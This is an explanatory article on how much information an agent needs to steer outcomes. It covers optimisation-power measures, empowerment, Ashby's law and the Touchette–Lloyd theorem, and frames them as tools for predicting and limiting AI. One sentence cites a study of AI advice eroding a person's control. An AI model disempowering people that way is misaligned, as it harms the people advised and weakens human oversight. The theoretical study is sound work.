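# How much an agent must know about the world to steer it, and what this means for predicting and controlling AI

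## What does it mean to steer the world, and why would that take information?

Steering the world means making some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room, and a chess program steers a game towards winning positions. Researchers in control theory, information theory and artificial intelligence (AI) have asked how much information such a system needs about its surroundings to succeed. If success takes information, an observer can infer part of what a system knows from what it achieves, and can perhaps limit what it achieves by limiting what it knows.

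Ear plugs and noise-cancelling headphones both reduce the noise a person hears. A foam plug absorbs sound, and it works the same way on an engine as on a voice. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy through a loudspeaker, so that the two waves cancel at the ear. This works only if the loudspeaker's signal tracks the noise, so playing a recording of last week's flight would add more noise.

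The extra equipment helps with the sounds that foam blocks poorly. *Sound Pressure Minimization at the Ear Drum for In-ear ANC Headphones* (2021) explains that a headphone's material blocks mainly middle and high frequencies, while active cancelling works mainly on low ones. Headphones that register the incoming sound can also filter it selectively, removing cabin hum and letting voices through.

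### The basic terms

The state, X, is the condition of the environment before the agent acts, the action, A, is what the agent does, and the outcome, Y, is the condition of the environment afterwards. For the headphones, X is the sound outside, A is the sound from the loudspeaker and Y is the sound at the ear drum. All three are random variables, since nobody knows in advance what the noise will be. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. The rule may be random, so it is usually written as a conditional probability, P(A | X). The dynamics, P(Y | X, A), describe how a state and an action lead to an outcome, which for the headphones is the physics of air and the ear canal.

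A policy is blind if its action is independent of the state, and sighted if its action depends on the state. Always doing the same thing is blind, and so is tossing a coin to decide. Control theory calls blind control open-loop and sighted control closed-loop or feedback control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, divide control into estimating the state, deciding what to do and acting. An open-loop controller, such as their examples of a throttle and a hand brake, skips the estimate. Headphone engineers use "feedback" more narrowly, for designs that rely on a microphone inside the ear, and call designs with an outer microphone "feedforward". Both designs are sighted, because the loudspeaker's signal depends on the noise.

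Three quantities from information theory make it possible to count. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A string of five fair coin flips has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. One flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because you can usually guess the result. Some works, such as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

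Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes, on average, from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X | A)

Suppose an agent sees the first two bits of the five-bit string and copies them into its action. Someone who knows the action still doesn't know the other three bits, so I(X;A) = 5 − 3 = 2 bits. A policy is blind exactly when I(X;A) is zero.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

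D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

Let Q be uniform over all 32 strings and P uniform over the eight that begin with 10. Every string that P allows is four times as likely under P as under Q, so D(P‖Q) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. KL divergence is not symmetric. Here D(Q‖P) is infinite, because Q gives some probability to strings that P rules out. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and A and the one they would have if they were independent. KL divergence can also compare the distribution of outcomes an agent produces with its goal distribution, the one it is trying to produce.

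Entropy helps explain why ear plugs work without any information. Touchette and Lloyd classify dynamics, for a fixed action, by their effect on entropy. Many-to-one dynamics send several states to the same outcome, so they can lower entropy by themselves. Foam does roughly this by reducing both loud and soft sounds to near silence. One-to-one dynamics only rearrange the states, so entropy stays the same. One-to-many dynamics add randomness. A blind policy can therefore do well when a many-to-one action is available, but it cannot lower entropy when every available action only rearranges the states.

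### The smallest example

The simplest such case has a single hidden bit X, set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. The agent picks a bit A, and the outcome Y is the exclusive-or of X and A, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ.

| Hidden bit X | Agent's bit A | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an agent cannot see X and picks A = 1 with some probability q. The outcome Y is 0 if both bits are 0, which has probability ½(1 − q), or if both are 1, which has probability ½q. These add up to ½ whatever q is, so the outcome has 1 bit of entropy whether the agent always plays 0, always plays 1 or chooses at random. The agent's action still affects the outcome in each round, since switching A with X held fixed would flip Y. But the agent cannot influence the distribution of outcomes, because it cannot tell which way the flip would go.

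An agent that sees X has complete control over the outcome Y. It can make Y always 0 by playing A = X, or always 1 by playing the opposite of X. Either way, the entropy of Y falls from 1 bit to 0, and the mutual information between action and state is 1 bit.

An agent with partial information about the state can partly control the outcome. Suppose the agent reads X through a sensor that is right nine times in ten, and plays whatever the sensor shows. The outcome is then 0 nine times in ten, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. The agent has removed 0.53 bits of entropy, and its action carries 0.53 bits of mutual information with the state. These two amounts are equal for a sensor of any quality in this exclusive-or example, but not in general.

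The blind agent is helpless only if the hidden bit is fair. If X is 0 nine times in ten, an agent that always plays 0 gets the outcome 0 nine times in ten, and an agent that always plays 1 gets the outcome 1 just as often. Knowing the odds lets a blind agent choose which outcome will be common, but it can't make the outcome more certain, because the entropy is 0.47 bits whichever it plays and higher if it mixes the two.

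The biased bit also shows that low entropy and success are different things. The two blind policies leave the same entropy, but an agent whose goal is Y = 0 does much better by always playing 0. The difference shows up in the KL divergence of the goal distribution from the actual one, which is 0.15 bits for always playing 0 and 3.3 bits for always playing 1. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, which uses the same device but calls it a controlled-NOT gate, therefore treats the ability to limit entropy as only a prerequisite of control.

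Information doesn't guarantee control either. Someone who carries an umbrella only on wet days is following a policy that has high mutual information with the weather but doesn't affect it.

### State, laws and goal

"Information about the world" can mean knowledge of the present state, of the laws by which the world changes, or of the goal. We can add the laws and the goal to the exclusive-or game with two more bits. A fair bit L, drawn once before play begins, decides whether the machine computes the exclusive-or or its opposite, and a bit G represents the outcome that somebody wants. The right action is then the exclusive-or of X, L and G. An agent that knows two of these bits, but considers both values of the third equally likely, succeeds half the time, no better than chance.

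The three bits differ in how long they stay useful. The state is new in every round, so a thousand rounds of perfect control require a thousand bits about X. The law stays the same, so an agent that has seen X, A and Y together once can work out L and use that bit in every later round. The goal bit stays useful until whoever sets the goal changes it.

The Haber process, which makes ammonia for nitrogen fertiliser, is another example of a short set of instructions that gives people a great deal of control over matter. Fritz Haber demonstrated it in the laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch scaled it up for the German company BASF, which opened the first plant in 1913. The core of the process is to pass nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at high pressure and about 400 to 500 °C, draw off the ammonia, and recycle the unreacted gas. Only about 15% of the gas reacts on each pass, but recycling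 brings the total close to complete conversion. Just under half of the people alive today depend on synthetic fertilisers, according to an estimate given by Our World in Data.

The plants' operators also need information about the state. For every batch, they must know that the tanks hold nitrogen and hydrogen and only traces of compounds containing oxygen, which the catalyst tolerates poorly. This requirement grows with the output, while the rule stays the same length. Chemists ran many experiments to find the rule (the first reaction chambers used osmium, before a far less expensive iron catalyst replaced it), and a full record of those experiments would be much longer than the rule. Regularities in nature let the short rule stand in for that record, so a plant that applies the rule doesn't need the record.

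Different theorems concern different kinds of information. Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on the value of knowing the state: each bit of that knowledge lowers entropy by at most one bit more than the best blind control can. They don't count knowledge of the dynamics, which the policy's designer may have in full. *General agents contain world models* (2025) does concern the dynamics, and proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment behaves. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. Further work treats the goal as a message and studies how much of it an onlooker could infer from the outcome. A limit on one kind of information does not carry over to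 the others, so an argument that conflates them can reach false conclusions.

### The agent structure problem

The converse question is whether something that reliably brings about an outcome must be modelling its environment. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety theory that studies what agents are in general, call this the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem*, a short online history of the idea, traces the problem's origin in that field to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

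The simplest affirmative answers fail on the examples above. Ear plugs reliably produce quiet but carry no information about the sound. In the exclusive-or game, a bare wire from X to A keeps the outcome at 0 forever. The wire carries one bit of mutual information per round, but nobody would call it a model of anything. A world model, in the sense that matters here, is information inside an agent that could be used to predict how its environment will behave. This is a much stronger property than mutual information between action and state.

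*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes the behaviour and the structure that a better version would have to connect. A system's behaviour is agent-like to the degree that it diverts events from their default course and towards a narrow target. The working hypothesis is that the structure has three parts: a world model that observations update, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values that selects among those results. By the paper's own account, this is not yet a conjecture, because most of the terms are not yet defined precisely enough to be true or false of anything.

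John Wentworth, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), asks whether systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small set of possible states very probably contain a world model and a search process. The post explains an earlier statement of the problem by Thomas Kwa, which lacked the word "robustly". Wentworth had always meant robustness to be part of the problem, and added the word after a reader raised the point. It helps exclude two counterexamples that readers proposed: a virus that sets a whole population coughing, and a script that takes over thousands of computers through a single unpatched flaw. Both push distant things towards a particular state without a model or plan, but they stop working when people acquire immunity or somebody patches the flaw, whereas an agent with a model could look for another way in. Natural selection is a harder case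 because it keeps adapting as conditions change, yet no part of it is obviously the model or the planner.

Look-up tables pose a different problem. For any successful policy, a table could list the right action for every possible sequence of observations. It would behave exactly like the original but have no real internal structure. It would also be enormous. With one yes-or-no observation per step, the fifty-step sequences alone would need about a million billion rows. *Towards a formalization* therefore suggests limiting the length of a policy's description so that only compressed policies qualify, in the hope that the structure lies in the compression. Garrabrant suggested also looking at how the table was made, because someone or something had to fill it in, and the agent-like architecture may lie in that history rather than in the table.

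Even a compact, robust agent might not have distinct parts that we could label, such as a world model. A reader of Wentworth's post argued that any agent that first models the world and then plans can be rewritten as one that interleaves the two steps. The new agent would reach the same plans without ever storing a model in its memory, though it would generally need more computation. If that is right, an agent's success alone cannot prove that it has a separate world model. A proof would need another premise, such as a limit on computation.

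## How is optimisation power measured?

Any theorem that links steering to knowing requires a measure of both. Mutual information measures how much an agent knows about the state. There are at least five candidate measures of steering, all in bits, and they can give different values for the same event.

A small game illustrates the disagreements. A ball starts in one of four pockets, with probability ¼ for each. From left to right, the pockets are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The agent must press one of two buttons. Wherever the ball starts, the left button moves it to the 3-point pocket and the right button moves it to the 0-point pocket. Without an agent, the ball stays where it is. The state X is the ball's starting pocket, and the outcome Y is its final pocket.

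### The rarity of the outcome

The measure best known in AI safety comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of the outcomes and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome in the absence of optimisation. The score depends on how likely the baseline was to do at least as well:

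OP(y) = −log₂ P(Y₀ ≽ y)

Here Y₀ is a random outcome from the baseline, and ≽ means "at least as good as". If one baseline outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the agent reached, the agent gets 10 bits. In the tray game, with the untouched ball as the baseline, the 3-point pocket is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The 0-point pocket is worth 0 bits, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst one.

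These bits measure how rare an outcome is, not how much it matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If nobody knows its position, setting it to save the world takes only one bit of optimisation.

Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, later described the measure in more detail in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). Altair's example uses three fair coins and a preference for heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible sequences have at least two heads. Altair calls this score absolute optimisation and the difference between two states' scores relative optimisation, so turning the last tail to heads gives 2 bits of relative optimisation.

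A positive score doesn't show that anything was optimising. The untouched ball averages 0.85 bits, since its four pockets score 2, 1, 0.42 and 0. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a related problem, comparing the measure to p-values. If we know that any optimiser nearby would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

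Because the formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, it can also give a higher score to a poor gamble than to a better certain outcome. *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals* (2023) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets the 3 scores 0.58 bits. An agent that gets the 0 half the time and the 4 half the time scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected value is 2 rather than 3.

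### Entropy reduction

Touchette and Lloyd measure control by how much uncertainty the agent removes:

ΔH = H(X) − H(Y)

The ball starts with 2 bits of entropy. Always pressing the left button reduces this to 0, so the agent scores 2 bits. Always pressing the right button also scores 2 bits, although it produces the worst outcome every time.

The measure is still useful for theorems, because reliable success requires low entropy. Each button sends several starting states to the same end state, so 2 bits is also the most entropy that any policy can remove without observing the world (the blind maximum).

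### Distance from a goal, and expected utility

KL divergence, D(P‖Q), measures optimisation power relative to a goal, where P is the distribution of outcomes that the agent produces and Q is the goal distribution. A smaller value means a closer match to the goal. The remaining difficulty is how to derive Q when the goal is a list of points or utilities.

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, answers this by turning a utility function u into a distribution. In base 2 the conversion is:

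Q(y) = 2^u(y) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(y)

For the tray, Z = 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15, so Q gives the four pockets probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(y) = log₂ Z − log₂(1/Q(y)). Averaging over the outcomes that the agent produces then gives:

E[u(Y)] = log₂ Z − Σ P(y) log₂(1/Q(y))

The sum is a description length. An efficient code for Q spends log₂(1/Q(y)) bits on outcome y, so better outcomes get shorter descriptions. In Wentworth's example, the code uses short strings for worlds that contain a finished house and long strings for worlds with a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the world's description.

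The sum also splits in two, because log₂(1/Q) = log₂(1/P) + log₂(P/Q). The first part averages to the entropy of Y and the second to the KL divergence:

E[u(Y)] = log₂ Z − H(Y) − D(P‖Q)

Z doesn't depend on what the agent does, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the sum of the entropy and the divergence. Always pressing left gives 3.91 − 0 − 0.91 = 3 points, while leaving the ball alone gives 3.91 − 2 − 0.41 = 1.5 points.

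Neither term is reliable by itself. The untouched ball is closer to Q in KL divergence (0.41 bits) than the ball that always lands in the best pocket (0.91 bits), because Q and the untouched ball's distribution are both spread out. Wentworth points out that the divergence is enough when the entropy is held constant, and that adding variables to the outcome can do this. For the tray, we can count a record of the starting pocket as part of the outcome and have Q give every starting pocket the same probability, wherever the ball lands. The entropy is then 2 bits whether the agent presses left, presses right or stays away. The divergences become 0.91, 3.91 and 2.41 bits respectively, so a lower divergence now corresponds to more points.

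The number of bits depends on the scale of the utility function, which is arbitrary. If we double all the points, the agent's preferences stay the same, but the gap in description length between the best and worst pockets grows from 3 bits to 6. If the utility function has no upper limit, Z may also be infinite. When a reader asked about this, Wentworth proposed leaving Q unnormalised and using only the differences between description lengths, which remain finite.

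### Steering capacity and empowerment

The measures so far score what an agent did with one goal. Steering capacity scores what it could do with any goal. Suppose that somebody gives the agent a random goal G, the agent acts, and an onlooker sees only the outcome. The capacity is the most that the onlooker could learn about the goal:

C = max I(G;Y)

The maximum is over the rules the agent could use to turn a goal and its observations into an action. In the tray game, the onlooker finds the ball at one end or the other and can distinguish two kinds of goal, so C is 1 bit. Seeing the ball's starting pocket wouldn't help the agent here, because each button does the same thing from every pocket. In other games, seeing the starting state can help a great deal. It can add more than one bit of capacity per bit observed, contrary to an earlier conjecture.

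For a blind agent, steering capacity is the same as an older quantity, empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. With Y in place of the sensor reading and a single action, this is:

E = max I(A;Y), over all distributions P(A)

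The two agree because a blind agent's goal can affect the outcome only through the action. The outcome therefore cannot carry more information about the goal than about the action, and a rule that encodes the goal in the action achieves the maximum.

In a deterministic environment with a known starting state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Maximising it therefore means moving to states from which the agent can reach the most future states within a set number of actions, as *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment falls to zero when every action leads to the same next state.

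*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes two ways to compute empowerment when the state varies. The general version first averages the dynamics over all states. The context-dependent version computes the capacity in each state and then averages the results. In the exclusive-or game with a fair hidden bit, the general version gives 0 bits and the context-dependent version gives 1 bit. The 1-bit figure is correct for an onlooker who knows the hidden bit and can work out the action from the outcome. But it would overstate the power of a blind agent, which can't bring about the outcome it wants.

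An agent's actions can also have distinguishable effects without giving it precise control. Suppose that each button dropped the ball at random into one of the two pockets on its side. An onlooker could still tell which button the agent had pressed, so the capacity would remain 1 bit, but the agent couldn't reach any single pocket more than half the time. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed their measure to separate these cases. They raise the agent's chance of reaching each possible goal to a power ζ, add up the results, and take the logarithm. With ζ = 2, two buttons that each send the ball to a certain pocket give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while the two random buttons give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

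Capacity measures an agent's potential influence, not its performance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising policy as a device for scoring the state, not a prediction of anyone's behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) drops the maximisation and averages the mutual information over the states an agent meets under its own policy, so the result measures the influence the agent exerts when it follows that policy.

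Capacity also doesn't measure whether the reachable outcomes are good. Buttons that led to the 1-point and 0-point pockets would also give 1 bit. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies how advice from an AI can erode a person's control. It uses empowerment only as a sanity check, because a loss of empowerment doesn't show how much of what the person wants has become unreachable.

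### Where the measures disagree

The table gives all five measures for the tray, in bits. Lower is better for divergence and description length. The last row is for a tray rigged so that both buttons tilt it left.

| Case | Rarity (average) | Entropy reduction | Divergence from goal | Description length | Steering capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Always right | 0 | 2 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 1 |
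| Coin toss picks the button | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 1 |
| No agent | 0.85 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.41 | – |
| Rigged tray, any press | 2 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

Only the description length ranks the cases in order of expected points, and it does so by construction. The coin toss and the untouched ball both average 1.5 points, but the rarity measure ranks the coin toss higher, while the divergence ranks the untouched ball higher.

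*Optimisation Measures* lists the properties that a formula for optimisation power should have. It should vary smoothly with its inputs and not depend on the unit or zero point of the utility function. It should be zero when expected utility doesn't change, and rise whenever expected utility rises. It should also be an average of scores for single outcomes, as entropy is an average of surprises. The post proves that any formula with all these properties is the expected value of a rescaled utility function, with the default at zero. A measure that captures more than expected utility must therefore lack at least one of them.

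Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging. His measure is the smallest KL divergence between the default distribution and any distribution at least as good as the one the agent achieved, so an agent gets no credit for disturbing the world more than its result required. The post extends this to losses by measuring how much disturbance it would take to get back to the default's expected utility. In the tray game, the coin toss and the untouched ball both score 0, which seems right, and always pressing right scores −1. Always pressing left is a fairly ordinary success, but it scores infinity because an average of 3 points leaves no probability for the three pockets where the default often puts the ball.

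### The choice of baseline

Yudkowsky's essay describes the baseline both as a random selection from the space of outcomes and as what would happen without optimisation. A summary in the 2012 repost *SEQ RERUN: Measuring Optimization Power* uses only the second description, defining the measure by how improbable success would be without the process. The two descriptions are equivalent for the tray but usually differ. Altair considers a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. One baseline spreads the samples evenly over all the space that contains both planets. A narrower one includes only the orbits that the rocket's fuel could reach, and the same landing then counts as far fewer bits.

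Optimisation power is measured against a baseline that describes the world without the agent, so learning more about the agent need not change the baseline. Some critics overlook this when they conclude that optimisation power is only a fact about the observer's ignorance, because a person who understood the agent completely would find its success unsurprising and give it no bits. Suppose an untidy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy by itself. A robot that tidies it scores 11 bits, and the score rises if we become surer that the room would have stayed untidy. We could estimate the baseline by setting up the same untidy room many times without the robot. The formal model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also takes the starting distribution as an explicit input, which an optimiser with zero power leaves unchanged.

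The score also needs correcting for what happens by default. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes subtracting the average score that the system reaches by default. For the tray, that average is 0.85 bits. After the correction, always pressing left scores 1.15 bits, always pressing right scores −0.85, and leaving the ball untouched scores 0 on average.

The rigged tray shows why optimisation power sometimes needs to be measured against a random policy rather than against the absence of an agent. Compared with leaving the ball untouched, any press on this tray scores the full 2 bits, even though it makes no difference which button the agent chooses. Compared with a random policy, which presses either button with equal probability, the press scores 0 bits, because the random policy does just as well. On the honest tray, always pressing left scores 1 bit against the same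 random policy. The random policy therefore isolates the effect of the agent's choices, whereas a null policy, which presses nothing, measures the effect of the agent's presence. An argument about what an agent knows needs the random policy as its baseline, since knowledge can affect the outcome only through choices.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores an agent by how well a utility function predicts its decisions, minus how well uniform guessing would predict them. A weakness of comparing with random choice is that the result depends on the list of actions. If we add a third button that does the same as the right one, random pressing finds the best pocket only a third of the time, and the score for always pressing left rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, even though what the agent can do hasn't changed.

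### How the outcomes are divided

Outcomes can be split as arbitrarily as actions. If we replace the 0-point pocket with 13 narrow ones, each also worth 0 points, there are now 16 outcomes, so getting the ball into the best pocket scores 4 bits instead of 2. We can fix this by weighing outcomes by probability instead of counting them. As long as the untouched ball lands in the best pocket a quarter of the time, the score stays at 2 bits however finely we divide the other pockets.

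Entropy reduction, by contrast, can change even when the agent's points do not. If the right button drops the ball into one of the 13 narrow pockets at random, the outcome has 3.70 bits of entropy, against 2.93 for the untouched ball. The agent that always presses right, which previously scored 2 bits, then scores −0.78 bits, although it earns the same points.

The problem gets worse with a complete description of the world. By the second law of thermodynamics, forcing Yudkowsky's switch into a known position moves at least a bit of entropy elsewhere, for instance as waste heat. The total entropy doesn't fall, so the agent has optimised something only because people care about the switch and not about the heat. Anyone measuring optimisation by entropy reduction therefore has to specify which variables count. Measuring empowerment requires the same choice, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and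 Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes it explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state that matter. The paper also adds noise to the sensor, because with continuous outcomes and perfect readings the capacity could be infinite, so the number of bits depends partly on how much noise the researcher assumes.

Even with the right variables, a valuable change may take very few bits of optimisation. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe, in which a random quarter of the possible states are terrible and the rest are fine. Avoiding every terrible state narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58. The reader acknowledged that most real goals are narrower, since only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a person's atoms produce a living person. But avoiding disaster can be a broad target, in which case a few bits are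 enough to achieve most of what matters.

### Resources

None of the five formulas includes time, energy or the number of attempts. A program that finds a good design in a second gets the same score as one that reaches it after a year of blind search. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) replied that resource use is already included, since an AI that runs out of time or memory before it achieves anything scores zero. But the score still doesn't distinguish successful agents that used few resources from those that used many.

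The obvious fix is to divide by time, and Altair would reserve the term "optimisation power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A commenter on the 2012 repost objected that such a rate is proportional to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent. Yudkowsky uses "optimisation power" for the result alone and defines intelligence separately, as efficient optimisation across many domains.

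Efficiency also depends on when one starts counting the effort. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did their work once, when they built it, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose reporting empowerment per joule, along with which energy flows are counted, how finely outcomes are divided and how far ahead they are measured. They warn that results are comparable only between systems measured under the same conventions.

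## How much better can a controller do when it sees the state of the world?

A blind agent cannot lower the entropy of the outcome in the exclusive-or game, but in the tray game it can remove 2 bits with one press of a button. Any general rule about the value of seeing the state must therefore separate the reduction in entropy due to an agent's information from the reduction that the dynamics allow even a blind agent to achieve. An early rule of this kind comes from a counting argument in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

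### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. For a water bath, each row might be a change in room temperature, each column a heater setting, and each entry the resulting water temperature. The regulator's task is to keep the outcome within a small acceptable set, whichever row comes up.

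Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. An outcome can then appear at most three times in the whole table, so it can cover at most three of the nine rows. However favourably the entries fall, the regulator ends up with at least three different outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes, and taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

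log(outcomes) ≥ log(disturbances) − log(responses)

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities or its logarithm. A regulator with few responses cannot cancel many disturbances. No invention can get around this, because the law concerns the ways of filling in a table, not the properties of any machine. A regulator can't always reach the minimum. In Ashby's nine-by-three example, it can't reduce the number of outcomes below five, because two of the rows contain only outcomes that appear in no other row.

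Counting disturbances ignores how likely each one is. *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (Touchette, 2000) gives the example, adapted from Norbert Wiener, of a railway signalman who must connect each incoming train's track to a single outgoing line. With eight equally busy tracks, he needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information per train. If every train comes in on track 1, he needs none, although there are still eight tracks. Entropy gives the right answer in both cases because it weights each possibility by its probability.

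Ashby also proved a version of the law for entropies. Let X be the disturbance, A the response and Y the outcome. The ban on repeated outcomes becomes the condition H(Y | A) ≥ H(X | A), which means that once we know the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. It follows that:

H(Y) ≥ H(X) − [H(A) − H(A | X)]

The expression in brackets is the mutual information, I(X;A). This version is more demanding than the counting one. A regulator that picks at random from a thousand responses has a lot of variety but zero mutual information, so under Ashby's condition it cannot lower the entropy.

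The condition is a strong assumption, because it means that when a regulator's response is fixed, different disturbances always produce different outcomes. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes that the law depends heavily on this way of counting disturbances, and that real applications must satisfy it. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) similarly objects that the traditional examples require a different response to every disturbance.

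One of Ashby's exercises shows how a regulator can succeed with fewer responses than there are disturbances. A butler has whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar, and one of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough, and the butler only needs to find out whether the guest is Mrs B.

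*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article, takes the objection further with the example of a bacterium. Its only two options are to increase or decrease its random movement, yet it copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity. It has to sense something about its surroundings to know when to switch, but each choice between two options carries at most one bit, and the rest of its success comes from moving at random.

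Ashby had already allowed for such cases. If every outcome appears k times in its column, the minimum variety of the outcomes falls by a further log k. In the entropy version, Ashby subtracts a constant, K, for the uncertainty that disappears even when the regulator never changes its response. The objections therefore count against the slogan that only "variety can destroy variety" more than against the mathematics. But Ashby assumed a value for K, and we need a way to calculate K if we want to infer what a regulator knows from how well it performs.

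### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

The theorem that Touchette and Lloyd published in 2000 in effect supplies this constant, and derives it from the dynamics alone:

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A)

Here ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) is the entropy that the agent removes, and B is the blind maximum, the most entropy that any blind policy could remove under the same dynamics, starting from any distribution of states. Rearranging gives a minimum for the agent's information:

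I(X;A) ≥ ΔH − B

An observer who knows the dynamics can calculate B in advance. If the agent removes more entropy than B, the mutual information between its actions and the state must be at least as large as the excess.

Trying each fixed action in turn is enough to find B. Touchette and Lloyd proved in 2004 that an agent that chooses blindly at random never removes more entropy than the best single action would from the same start. The agent's outcomes are a mixture of the outcomes of its individual actions, and a mixture has at least the average entropy of its components.

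Their 2000 proof places the system and its controller inside a larger closed system and uses the fact that the total entropy cannot change. The 2004 proof of the same result (theorem 10) needs only the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

Consider all the occasions on which a sighted agent takes some particular action, a. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, P(X | a), which is usually narrower than P(X). What happens next is exactly what would happen if a blind agent that always took action a had started from P(X | a). By definition, no blind agent can remove more than B bits from any starting distribution, so:

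H(X | A = a) − H(Y | A = a) ≤ B

This holds for every action that the agent takes. Averaging over the actions, each weighted by how often the agent takes it, gives:

H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B

Learning the action can only reduce our average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y | A). Replacing H(Y | A) with H(Y) therefore makes the left side smaller or leaves it unchanged:

H(X | A) − H(Y) ≤ B

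Finally, we add I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X | A) to both sides. The two H(X | A) terms cancel, leaving the theorem:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

The averaged inequality is Ashby's condition with B in place of K. Ashby had to assume the condition held for a given regulator, but using the blind maximum ensures that it holds for every policy.

### A guessing game

Suppose a computer picks a five-digit binary string at random, with all 32 strings equally likely, and an agent enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer changes the string to 00000. Otherwise, the string stays the same. The agent tries to make the final string as predictable as possible.

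A blind agent might always guess 11111. This is right in one case in 32, and the string then becomes 00000. As a result, 00000 now has probability 2/32, 11111 has probability zero, and the other 30 strings still have probability 1/32 each. The entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. Any other fixed guess lowers the entropy by the same amount, except 00000, which changes nothing.

An agent that sees the first digit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones, guessing 11111 or 01111. It will be right for two of the 32 strings. Each extra digit doubles the number of strings that the agent can get right. If it is right for k strings other than 00000, the final entropy is:

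H(Y) = 5 − ((k + 1)/32) log₂(k + 1)

| Digits seen | Strings guessed correctly | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Minimum information implied by the theorem (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

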